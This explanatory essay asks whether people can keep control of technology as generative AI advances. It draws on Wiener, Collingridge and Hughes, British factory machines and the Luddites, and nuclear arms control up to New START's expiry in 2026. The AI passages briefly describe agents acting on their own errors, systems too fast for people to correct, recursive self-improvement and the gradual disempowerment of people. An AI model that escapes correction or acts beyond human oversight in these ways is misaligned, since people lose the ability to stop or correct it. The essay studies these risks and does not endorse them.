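# Whether people can keep control of technology as generative AI and computing advance

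## What controlling a technology means, and why AI is said to change it

People often argue that humans have always ended up in control of their tools and will therefore end up in control of artificial intelligence (AI) too. This claim tends to rest on one of two arguments. The first is that factories, reactors and airliners initially alarmed people, but institutions caught up with each of them. The second is that people build machines, so a machine can contain nothing its builders did not put into it, and they must always be able to interfere with it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), often met the second argument, and in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) he urged readers to reject it entirely.

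The argument from the record needs to be tested against four older technologies (factory machines, nuclear weapons, cockpit automation and automated share trading) and four present developments (AI assistants, AI agents, supercomputing and AI that helps to build AI). Even a clean record would be weaker evidence than it seems. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that in systems where disaster is rare, such as nuclear power, a low death toll over a few decades may reflect good management or may only mean that the period was too short for a disaster to occur.

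### The four parts of control

Control of a technology is people's ability to decide how to use it, see what it does, correct or stop it, and do without it if necessary. People can have some of these abilities and lack others. A driver, for example, can decide where to go, see the road and brake, but may be unable to live without a car. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Momentum*, describes how Americans built remote suburbs and dismantled public transport after adopting the car, so that daily life in most American cities now requires one. The dense old cities that buses and trolleys served well no longer exist, so people cannot go back to them.

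Control over a technology includes being able to do without it, because an off switch is worth little to people who cannot manage without the technology. Every computer has a switch, but in his lecture *Are We In Control?*, the Berkeley computer scientist Edward Lee (2022) asked what would happen today if people had to shut down all the computers on the planet.

### Control of machines and control of people

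In his essay *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee also asks who "we" refers to. He finds the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything absurd, and wonders whether "we" means Silicon Valley's engineers, Wall Street's investors or politicians.

His question distinguishes whether people control the machine from which people use it to control others. Discussions of AI often conflate the two. Suppose a ministry runs a camera network that does exactly what officials ask. The officials decide how it is used, see its output and can turn it off. The residents it films can do none of this. Better control by the officials may even leave the residents worse off, so it doesn't resolve concerns about the ministry's power over them.

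The historical claim is also much easier to defend if it means only that somebody could switch the machine off, which was nearly always true. Whether the people it harmed could switch it off, or make the owner do so, varies greatly from case to case.

### The Collingridge dilemma

How much people can change a technology depends largely on timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people could change a technology easily, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they know, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge was concerned with the control of people as well as machines, and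 wanted people who are usually left out of decisions about technology to have more say, at the expense of established interests.

Changing a technology late is expensive because it has become entrenched. Firms, jobs and habits grow up around it, as do groups with an interest in keeping it. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", and he listed signs that it will be high: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these signs in nuclear power, the American space shuttle, system-built tower blocks and big irrigation schemes. Competition makes the problem worse, because firms or nations racing to develop one option stop considering others. He therefore advised keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding decisions that people cannot take in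 small steps. Following that advice means giving up some economies of scale.

Societies have controlled some new technologies, so the dilemma cannot hold in its strongest form. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and judges that industrial democracies did rather well. Many of the new technologies caused familiar harms. Regulators understood air pollution, for example, so countries did start to clean up cars, though only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to understand, but a limited number of competent organisations ran them, everyone agreed that a crash or a meltdown would be dreadful, and engineers could add layers of precaution. Early recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s depended on public funding and a small community of researchers, and a moratorium held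 while experts assessed the danger.

The same article lists AI among the hard cases, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. These are names for loose collections of activities, so a rule aimed at the name will tend to cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. The article also says that regulation can lag behind and then catch up, as it did in the article's success stories, only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether that condition holds.

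### Technological momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes took a related view in his history of electric power, treating electrification as a system that included banks, utility managers, engineering schools, regulators and public opinion as well as dynamos and wires. According to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), social pressures and technical possibilities together determine the course of such a technology, rather than the technology itself or its inventors alone. Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to describe how society shapes technical systems when they are young, but the systems increasingly shape society as they become large and established. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the debate, places the idea between technological determinism, which treats technology as the cause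 of social change, and social constructivism, which explains technology by the society that makes it.

Feenberg gives ordinary causes for this mechanism. An organisation's culture forms around its early technical choices and excludes alternatives, and changing direction often costs a great deal. The same thing happens in single firms. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, recalls that the inventor Elmer Sperry rarely found a manufacturer willing to abandon products in which it had invested skill and capital, so he often had to create a new organisation to make and sell each new device.

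Hughes also describes a case in which politics held a system back. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago drew its electricity from one consolidated system at low cost. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, and a Londoner could use several incompatible kinds of electricity in a day. The cause was a series of Acts of Parliament, starting in 1882, rather than any lack of skill among British engineers. The Acts kept supply inside parish and county boundaries, because a local council could not regulate or buy out a system that spread beyond its own territory. Local government kept its control, but Londoners' electricity was expensive and they used it sparingly. The case is evidence against claims that a technology's growth is unstoppable or that controlling it is cheap.

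### Autonomous technology and its critics

A more pessimistic tradition holds that people have lost control of technology. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined it in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), with sections on lost mastery, momentum and what he calls technological drift, a matter of "uncertainty and unintention". Technology drifts in this sense when it produces results that nobody intended, even if no machine has a will of its own.

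In *Technology and History* (1986), the historian Melvin Kranzberg dismissed the claim that technology has outrun human control, which he found in Winner and in the French thinker Jacques Ellul, as an intellectual cliché of the time. Social constructionists reply in more detail, arguing that designs could have been different. Hughes reports the bicycle example that the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made famous. In the late nineteenth century, sporting cyclists, touring cyclists, women and elderly men wanted different things from a bicycle, and producers built different machines for them. Which machine survived depended on the strength of the groups behind it. The designers of the wartime plutonium reactors similarly disagreed about cooling. DuPont's engineers favoured gas, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth, and Eugene Wigner, also a physicist, recommended water,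 which the project eventually adopted.

This is a good argument against the idea that a technology could only ever have taken one form. It is a much weaker argument that people can change that form after cities and industries have been built around it. It is also no reassurance to the weaker groups, who didn't get the form they wanted.

Powerful people's beliefs about whether technology can be controlled may matter in their own right. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people think it does, and this belief has real consequences. For example, a minister who believes the course of AI is inevitable is unlikely to try to change it.

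### Whether anyone ever had control

Lee rejects the idea that people design technology from above, which he calls "digital creationism". In *Are We Losing Control?* he compares software to the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copied the boats that came home, so the sea determined which designs lasted, and the builders only supplied the variations. Similarly, he thinks existing tools, languages and libraries shape what programmers write more than their own decisions do, and the surrounding culture determines which software survives. People and technology evolve together, as when Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook. Lee therefore answers no to the question in his title: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He says people can nudge technology, however, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker.

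If Lee is right, the argument from the record fails because there is no history of control to extend. But he sets a very high standard for control, which is that someone determines the outcome of technological development as a whole. By that standard, nobody controls a language or a market either. Stopping one machine, banning one use or repairing one dangerous design requires far less control, and people have done all three. The supertanker comparison is also a reason for concern, because nudging the ship works only while it is still far from the rocks.

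### Wiener's warning about speed

Wiener began his case against the argument from origins with checkers. Programs of the late 1950s could review past games and adjust the weight they gave each factor in play. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. The programmer had supplied every factor the machine could consider but still could not foresee its tactics.

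However, a machine can escape correction just by being quick, without outwitting anyone. Wiener granted that people may, in principle, come to understand any machine they build, but if they understand it only after it has finished its task, their criticism comes too late to be useful. He compared this to driving, where the car may hit the wall before the driver can see the danger and react.

Control therefore needs information as well as the power to act. Wiener compared people who do not know when to turn a machine off to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. People may lack the information they need because a machine works too fast or because they neglect to check it. Neglect can lead to failure even when events move slowly. Wiener imagined a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible, whose owner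 goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

It follows that when a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to step in, its makers must be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Human understanding of machines should also keep pace with what the machines can do. This second demand suggests judging the cases by whether they show a balance of control, a lasting state in which people can correct a technology about as fast as it causes harm. Whether a machine meets that standard depends not only on its speed but also on whether its errors are small and reversible and whether anyone is watching for them.

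### Generative AI, AI agents and related terms

Generative AI systems are trained on large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or other content on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made them familiar to the public. Engineers build such a system by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the output is close to what they want, rather than by writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The result is called a model, and engineers can learn only a little about what it will do next by reading its numbers.

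An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line (a window for typing commands to a computer). When asked about competitors' prices, a chatbot writes a paragraph, while an agent may open the websites, copy the figures, run a calculation and email the result. An agent may therefore act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's mistakes usually have no effect until a person relies on them.

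A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model can lose this label without changing, when more capable models are released.

Compute is the computing power needed to train an AI model and to run it each time someone uses it. Specialists count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute comes from physical chips that someone has to make, house and power.

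Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, which is close to Wiener's demand about purpose. An aligned system can still serve a bad intention, so successful alignment would improve people's control of the machine without settling who uses it to control other people.

### Claimed differences from earlier tools

People who doubt that the record of controlling earlier technologies applies to AI usually rely on claims that remain unsettled. One is that AI can act without a person operating it, though trading programs were buying and selling shares without a person behind each order long before generative AI. Another is that AI can replace judgement as well as physical and routine work, so the people who would have caught an error may no longer be there or may have lost the skill to catch it. Pilots and their employers have dealt with a version of this problem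 for decades.

The last claim is that AI can help to improve itself, which might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. This too has a mild precedent. Lee points out that computers already teach people to program, through editors, code libraries and search engines. People still do part of the work in this process. Despite the precedent, Lee sees a break with the past because he thinks the machines are developing their own agency.

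Expectations about the outcome range widely. The normal-technology view is that AI will spread slowly and stay under the control of people and institutions, as electricity did. That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because electric power is one of the systems in which Hughes saw momentum. Gradual disempowerment, at the other end of the range, is the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

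Four questions make the older cases comparable with the present ones:

1. Who could stop or change the technology? The answer has to name particular people, since an owner, a government and a worker at the machine rarely have the same powers.
2. How fast did harm come, compared with correction? This is Wiener's test, and it covers the time people took to notice the harm as well as the time they took to act.
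3. What restored control, and after how long? A remedy that came after forty years did nothing for those who lived through the forty years.
4. Is that remedy available for AI? It may have depended on something AI lacks, such as a small number of sites, a slow pace of change or a kind of harm that people already understood.

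## Factory machines in Britain, 1770 to 1870

Britain's factory machines are the best-known example of a technology that people first feared and later accepted. By 1870 wages were rising, inspectors visited the mills and unions negotiated pay. That outcome is reassuring, but it took most of a century, and many weavers who were young in 1800 died before it came.

### Spinners and weavers

The two main steps in making cotton cloth are spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Machines took over spinning first. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours in 1780 and 300 by about 1795.

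Hand spinners lost their trade, but many of them took up weaving. Cheap yarn had created a huge demand for weavers, and the work was easy to learn, cost little to start and could fit around family life at home. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 and then gave up trying to stop them. Many economists concluded that machinery would always create as much work as it destroyed. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, still told the House of Commons this in 1819, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book to say that he had changed his mind.

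The fate of the handloom weavers probably changed this. In their best years, from about 1780 to 1800, they could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Their average pay was 20 shillings a week in 1806, still twice what a factory worker earned, but just over 8 shillings in 1820. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought about 281 pounds of provisions around 1800 but only 103 pounds from 1818 to 1825.

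Acemoglu and Johnson connect this collapse with the power loom, but their own figures suggest it had other causes too. Piece rates had been falling since 1800, yet in 1813 Britain still had only about 2,400 power looms, compared with 212,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was so easy to take up that people kept joining the trade even as pay fell, and war disrupted the export markets. The power loom then removed any hope of recovery. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a cottage weaver, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms.

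Even so, more than 200,000 people were still weaving by hand in the early 1830s. Some hated the idea of factory discipline, but most had few alternatives, because the mills did not grow fast enough to employ them and their owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. The historian E. P. Thompson, on whom Acemoglu and Johnson draw, thought the loss of independence mattered as much as the loss of pay. Mill employers decided when people started, when they ate and how hard they worked, all of which handloom weavers had decided for themselves.

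### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Many of them had worked with machines all their lives, though their name now means an enemy of all technology. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began, stocking knitters had used knitting frames for generations. They wanted a say in how employers used the machines, and they objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make shoddy stockings out of flat cloth. They often smashed one employer's frames and spared those of a neighbour who paid the agreed rate.

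Elsewhere, the machines themselves threatened workers. Yorkshire's croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that could replace them. Crowds in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked mills with power looms.

Textile workers had already tried lawful means. Weavers petitioned for a minimum wage, which the Commons rejected in 1808. The croppers could appeal to a Tudor statute against gig mills until Parliament repealed it in 1809. A bill to regulate the knitting trade failed in the Lords in 1812, and in 1813 and 1814 Parliament repealed the old laws on wage-setting and apprenticeship. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to band together for higher pay. Factory owners agreed not to hire people who had left another local employer, and nobody prosecuted them.

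The Luddites did not keep any of the new machines out for long. The government sent about 12,000 troops against them, and Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Some Nottingham employers did raise pay for a while, and the lace manufacturer John Heathcoat moved to Devon after Luddites wrecked his Loughborough factory in 1816.

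### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

War and bad harvests also caused hardship in the Luddite years, so it is hard to tell how much of the unrest came from machinery. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) separates these causes better for a later wave of riots in the countryside.

Hand threshing, which loosens grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying these machines, and more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest followed across 45 counties. Farmers received letters from a fictional "Captain Swing" demanding higher wages and an end to the machines. One letter threatened a farmer in Dover with hanging ("you shall have a SWING") unless he put his machine away by Monday, according to Age of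 Revolution's *Captain Swing and the last great rising of agricultural labourers*.

Caprettini and Voth located threshing machines through newspaper advertisements and farm surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. This difference doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots, because farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots.

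To deal with this problem, the study used differences in soil between parishes. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay parishes therefore had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how rebellious their labourers were. They also had fewer riots in 1830 to 1832, although they had been no quieter than other parishes before. With this method, each additional machine was estimated to lead to about 6.5 more riots, up from 0.4 in the simple comparison.

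The higher figure is too large to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The records missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertised one. Each recorded machine probably stands for several unrecorded ones, so the study is much better evidence that machines caused riots than of how many riots they caused.

People seem to have accepted machines much more readily when they could find other work. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive because they could not use the soil method for it, but it fits the earlier experience of the hand spinners.

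The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government did not carry out. The rioters may still have had some effect. Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that connects the riots with the parliamentary reform of 1832. *Rage Against the Machines*, the 2017 working-paper version of Caprettini and Voth's article, also reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article does not repeat this finding, so the finding deserves less weight.

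### Engels' pause

A country can grow richer while trades such as weaving and threshing collapse, so the wider dispute is about whether British workers as a whole gained. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by 12%. He named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

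If output per worker and wages are both set at 100 in 1780, output per worker reached 146 by 1840 and wages reached 112. Wages were then 77% of what they would have been had they kept pace with output. By 1900, output per worker was at 277 and wages were at 250, or 90% of that level. On these figures, wages grew faster than output per worker after 1840, which cut the shortfall from 23% to 10%.

Allen built the wage series by dividing Charles Feinstein's estimates of manual workers' earnings by a cost-of-living index. He added 14% to represent salaried and self-employed people. For output he used national income estimates that exist only for a few years, such as 1780, 1801 and 1831, and filled in the years between them, so the lines on his graph are smoother than the economy's actual path.

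Both of his headline figures need correcting, according to Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. Nicholas Crafts had helped to produce the output estimates that Allen used. He calculates that the method gives a 39% rise in output per worker, and that Allen's own price index gives an 18% rise in wages. He also quotes two more optimistic wage estimates, one by Gregory Clark and one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, though he sees no good reason to prefer either. The choice between them decides whether there was a gap at all:

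| Estimate for 1840 (1780 = 100) | Output per worker | Real wages | Wages as % of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2009 | 146 | 112 | 77 |
| As corrected in 2020 | 139 | 118 | 85 |
| With Humphries and Weisdorf's wages | 139 | 135 | 97 |
| With Clark's wages | 139 | 146.5 | 105 |

Clark and Feinstein disagree about prices, especially after 1815, but hardly at all about how much money workers received. Clark originally gave bread and flour 18.5% of a working family's budget, while Feinstein gave them about 30%. Acemoglu and Johnson explain that Clark's figure was low partly because he included a political pamphlet from 1734. He later dropped the pamphlet and raised the share, but the two sides still use different bread prices. Allen argues that even Clark's index shows a pause in wage growth, though a milder one. Handloom weavers' pay collapses on either index.

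A separate question is whether employers took what workers failed to gain. Crafts says that answering it requires a different measure of wages. A worker's living standard depends on the price of what he buys, such as bread, but the share of income he receives depends on the price of what the country produces. Labour's share of national income in year *t* is

share in 1800 × (real product wage in *t* ÷ real product wage in 1800) ÷ (output per worker in *t* ÷ output per worker in 1800),

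where the real product wage is money pay divided by the average price of national output. Cotton goods became much cheaper and food did not, so wages grew faster on this measure. Allen's figures have labour's share falling from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860, while Crafts has it rising to 60.2%. Profits also took a larger share in Crafts's figures, mainly at the expense of landowners.

Crafts adds that population growth roughly tripled after 1770. He estimates that under earlier conditions, such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, so even a small rise was an achievement. His corrections weaken the claim that the industrial revolution enriched employers at the expense of the average worker, but they do not overturn the finding that real wages grew slowly.

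### Laws, unions, votes and new work

Parliament first passed laws on cotton mills in 1802, to protect apprentices, and again in 1819, to limit children's work, but neither law had effective enforcement. The Factory Act of 1833 created four paid inspectors who could enter textile mills. It barred most mills from employing children under nine, and limited those aged nine to twelve to nine hours a day. In 1844 Parliament extended protection to women and required owners to fence dangerous machinery, and in 1847 it set a ten-hour day for women and for workers under eighteen. By 1867 the Acts covered many other industries.

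Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824. An 1825 law restored some restrictions but left unions free to bargain over wages and hours. Union funds had no secure legal protection until 1871. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and that year's reform mostly helped the middle class. Many urban working men could not vote until 1867.

Average wages began to grow steadily around 1840, long before most workers could vote, so wider voting rights cannot have started the recovery in wages. Workers also did not elect the Parliament that sent inspectors into the mills. They campaigned for shorter hours from outside it, with allies among clergymen, reformers and landowners who did not own factories and had little to lose from regulating them.

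New kinds of work also strengthened workers' bargaining position. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, railways and heavy industry created new tasks on a large scale, mostly after 1850, and manufacturers hired more people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. An employer who needs such people and can't easily replace them has to take their demands seriously.

Cotton spinning shows how strong workers' bargaining power could be. In the mid-1820s, mill owners who were tired of strikes asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a spinning mule that would weaken the spinners' trade by needing less skill to run. He built the self-acting mule, but mills still needed a "minder" to look after each pair of machines. The minders could bargain because production stopped without them, and they went on to form one of the strongest unions in Victorian Britain. Handloom weavers could not bargain with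 cloth merchants in this way once mills could supply the same cloth.

### Whether growth alone would have been enough

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the recovery was not automatic. In this paper and in their book *Power and Progress* (2023), they distinguish a worker's average productivity from marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add. Suppose a mill installs machines that let 50 people produce what 100 used to. Output per worker has doubled, but the owner has no reason to hire another worker or raise the wages of the 50. Wages rise if the mill expands enough, if other industries take on the people it no longer needs, or if new technology gives workers new tasks. Even then, workers may get little of the gain unless they have the power to claim it. Acemoglu and Johnson regard both the direction of technology and the organisation of factories as choices people could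 have made differently.

Allen gives a reply to this in which growth does nearly all the work. In his model, workers save nothing, and investment comes from the income of capitalists and landowners:

investment = (0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share) × national income.

New technology after 1800 raised the demand for machines, buildings and housing. Capital was scarce, so profits rose, and capitalists invested part of them. By the middle of the century the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and further growth began to raise wages. Allen's model contains no unions, votes or factory inspectors, yet it reproduces the timing of when wages began to rise. When he removes population growth from the simulation, the pause in wage growth disappears, because the economy has fewer additional workers to equip.

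Allen's model is a serious challenge to any account that credits political reform with raising wages, but it has two weaknesses. Allen designed it to explain a large shift of income from labour to capital, and if Crafts is right, that shift hardly happened. The model also covers only pay. Faster investment would not by itself have fenced machinery or taken eight-year-olds out of mills, and the Factory Acts have a much better claim to credit for those changes.

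Both explanations also assume that employers need workers. In Allen's model, capital and labour are poor substitutes, so investment raises wages because more capital is of little use without people to work with it. The unions in Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation depend on the same need, since a strike is only a threat if the employer needs the strikers.

### Answers to the four questions

Mill owners could stop the machines and Parliament could regulate them, but the people whose livelihoods the machines destroyed had neither power. For a quarter of a century, the law forbade them even to bargain together.

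The harm came slowly by modern standards. Weavers' pay took 14 years to halve, and the power loom took decades to spread. Correction was even slower. The first effective inspectors arrived about sixty years after the first water-powered cotton mills. This delay doesn't fit the Collingridge dilemma well, because Parliament did not have to wait for the effects to become known. Weavers were describing them in petitions by 1808, but the people who understood the harm lacked the power to correct it.

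The balance returned gradually. Factory inspection began in 1833, wages began to grow steadily around 1840, and many working-class men gained the vote in 1867. The balance never returned for the handloom weavers, whose numbers had fallen to about 3,000 by 1862.

Most of these remedies are available for AI in some form. Legislatures can regulate AI companies and appoint inspectors, and workers in democracies already have the vote. But in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of *Power and Progress* and two other histories, Chesterman (2025) finds a "catastrophic mismatch" between those with the leverage to govern AI and those with an interest in doing so. There was a similar mismatch in the Parliament of 1812. Acemoglu and Johnson expect workers to share in the gains if firms use AI to give them new tasks, and to lose ground if firms use it mainly to replace or monitor them.

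Bargaining power is the remedy most in doubt, because it depended on employers needing workers, and some people expect AI to remove that need. In the nineteenth century, legal rights did not make up for a lack of bargaining power. Handloom weavers could lawfully form unions from 1824, but their weekly pay fell from about 8 shillings in 1820 to about 6 in 1830.

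## Nuclear weapons since 1945

The handloom weavers' ruin took decades, which gave Parliament time to correct some of the harm the mills did to other workers. Nuclear weapons allow much less time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and it can't be recalled after launch. Yet no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when American bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People who trust in human control of technology often cite this record, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to luck rather than control.

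### The plan for international ownership

Some physicists saw the danger of an arms race before anyone had built a bomb, and Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about it in 1944. After the war, the US government asked five consultants, including former Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. They gave their answer in less than eight weeks, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

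*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international authority own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. The authority would run the dangerous plants and leave safer work, including most research, to nations and private firms. Dean Acheson's supervising committee saw little hope in an agency that could only police national programmes. The same materials and plants can serve power stations and bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. If the authority alone could lawfully mine uranium, a country that opened its own mine would be breaking the rules whatever it planned to do with the ore.

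The authority would take over in stages, starting with raw materials and ending with explosives. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some point, but not necessarily at the start. It would also have to share some secrets just to discuss the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that those secrets might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the delegates (quoted in Williams 2005). The consultants' version had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added swift penalties for violators and said no country should be able to veto them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the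 opposite order, with countries banning and destroying atomic weapons before settling the inspections. On 1 July the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviets wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before it could inspect other countries. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan and call its failure "overdetermined". Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two countries' interests clashed around the world, and Washington had given up hope by the middle of 1946. Their account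 of Soviet motives is less certain because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

This failure happened because governments did not trust each other enough to act. The Collingridge dilemma does not explain it, because in 1946 everyone had already seen what the bomb could do, and change was still easy when the world had one small arsenal and very few nuclear plants.

### Locks, test bans and inspections

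Governments then added controls gradually, starting with the weapons themselves. A nuclear force must always fire when a leader orders it to and never fire otherwise, and measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American weapons in Europe. These are coded locks that prevent a crew from arming a weapon until a higher command releases the code. Commanders worried that the locks would slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force denied.

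Test bans followed visible harm. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over inhabited Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but they went on testing underground. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. North Korea is the only country that has openly tested a weapon since 1998.

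Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, but they promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. In return, the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.

A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its accounts with their own measurements. They use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They aim to notice quickly if enough for a bomb goes missing. The IAEA puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspection works because a bomb needs one of these materials, and making either usually takes a large plant.

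An audit of declared material can miss a secret plant, however. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a weapons programme mostly without their knowledge, and the IAEA then drew up an agreement giving them wider access in countries that accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

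### Forecasts, warheads and the end of New START

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said he feared that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts at control failed, so the lower number is decent evidence that they did some good. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't explain all of the difference, because some countries relied on American protection or found the bomb too expensive.

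The number of warheads has also fallen by 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of the cuts came in the 1990s, after the Cold War. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, estimates in its annual assessment, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), that armed forces have about 9,745 of these warheads available for use and keep between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert.

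The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. SIPRI's estimate of the number available for use was about 130 higher for January 2026 than for a year earlier, partly because of new information about Russia. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

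President Putin offered to keep the limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Each country now has to judge the other's compliance without treaty inspections or data exchanges.

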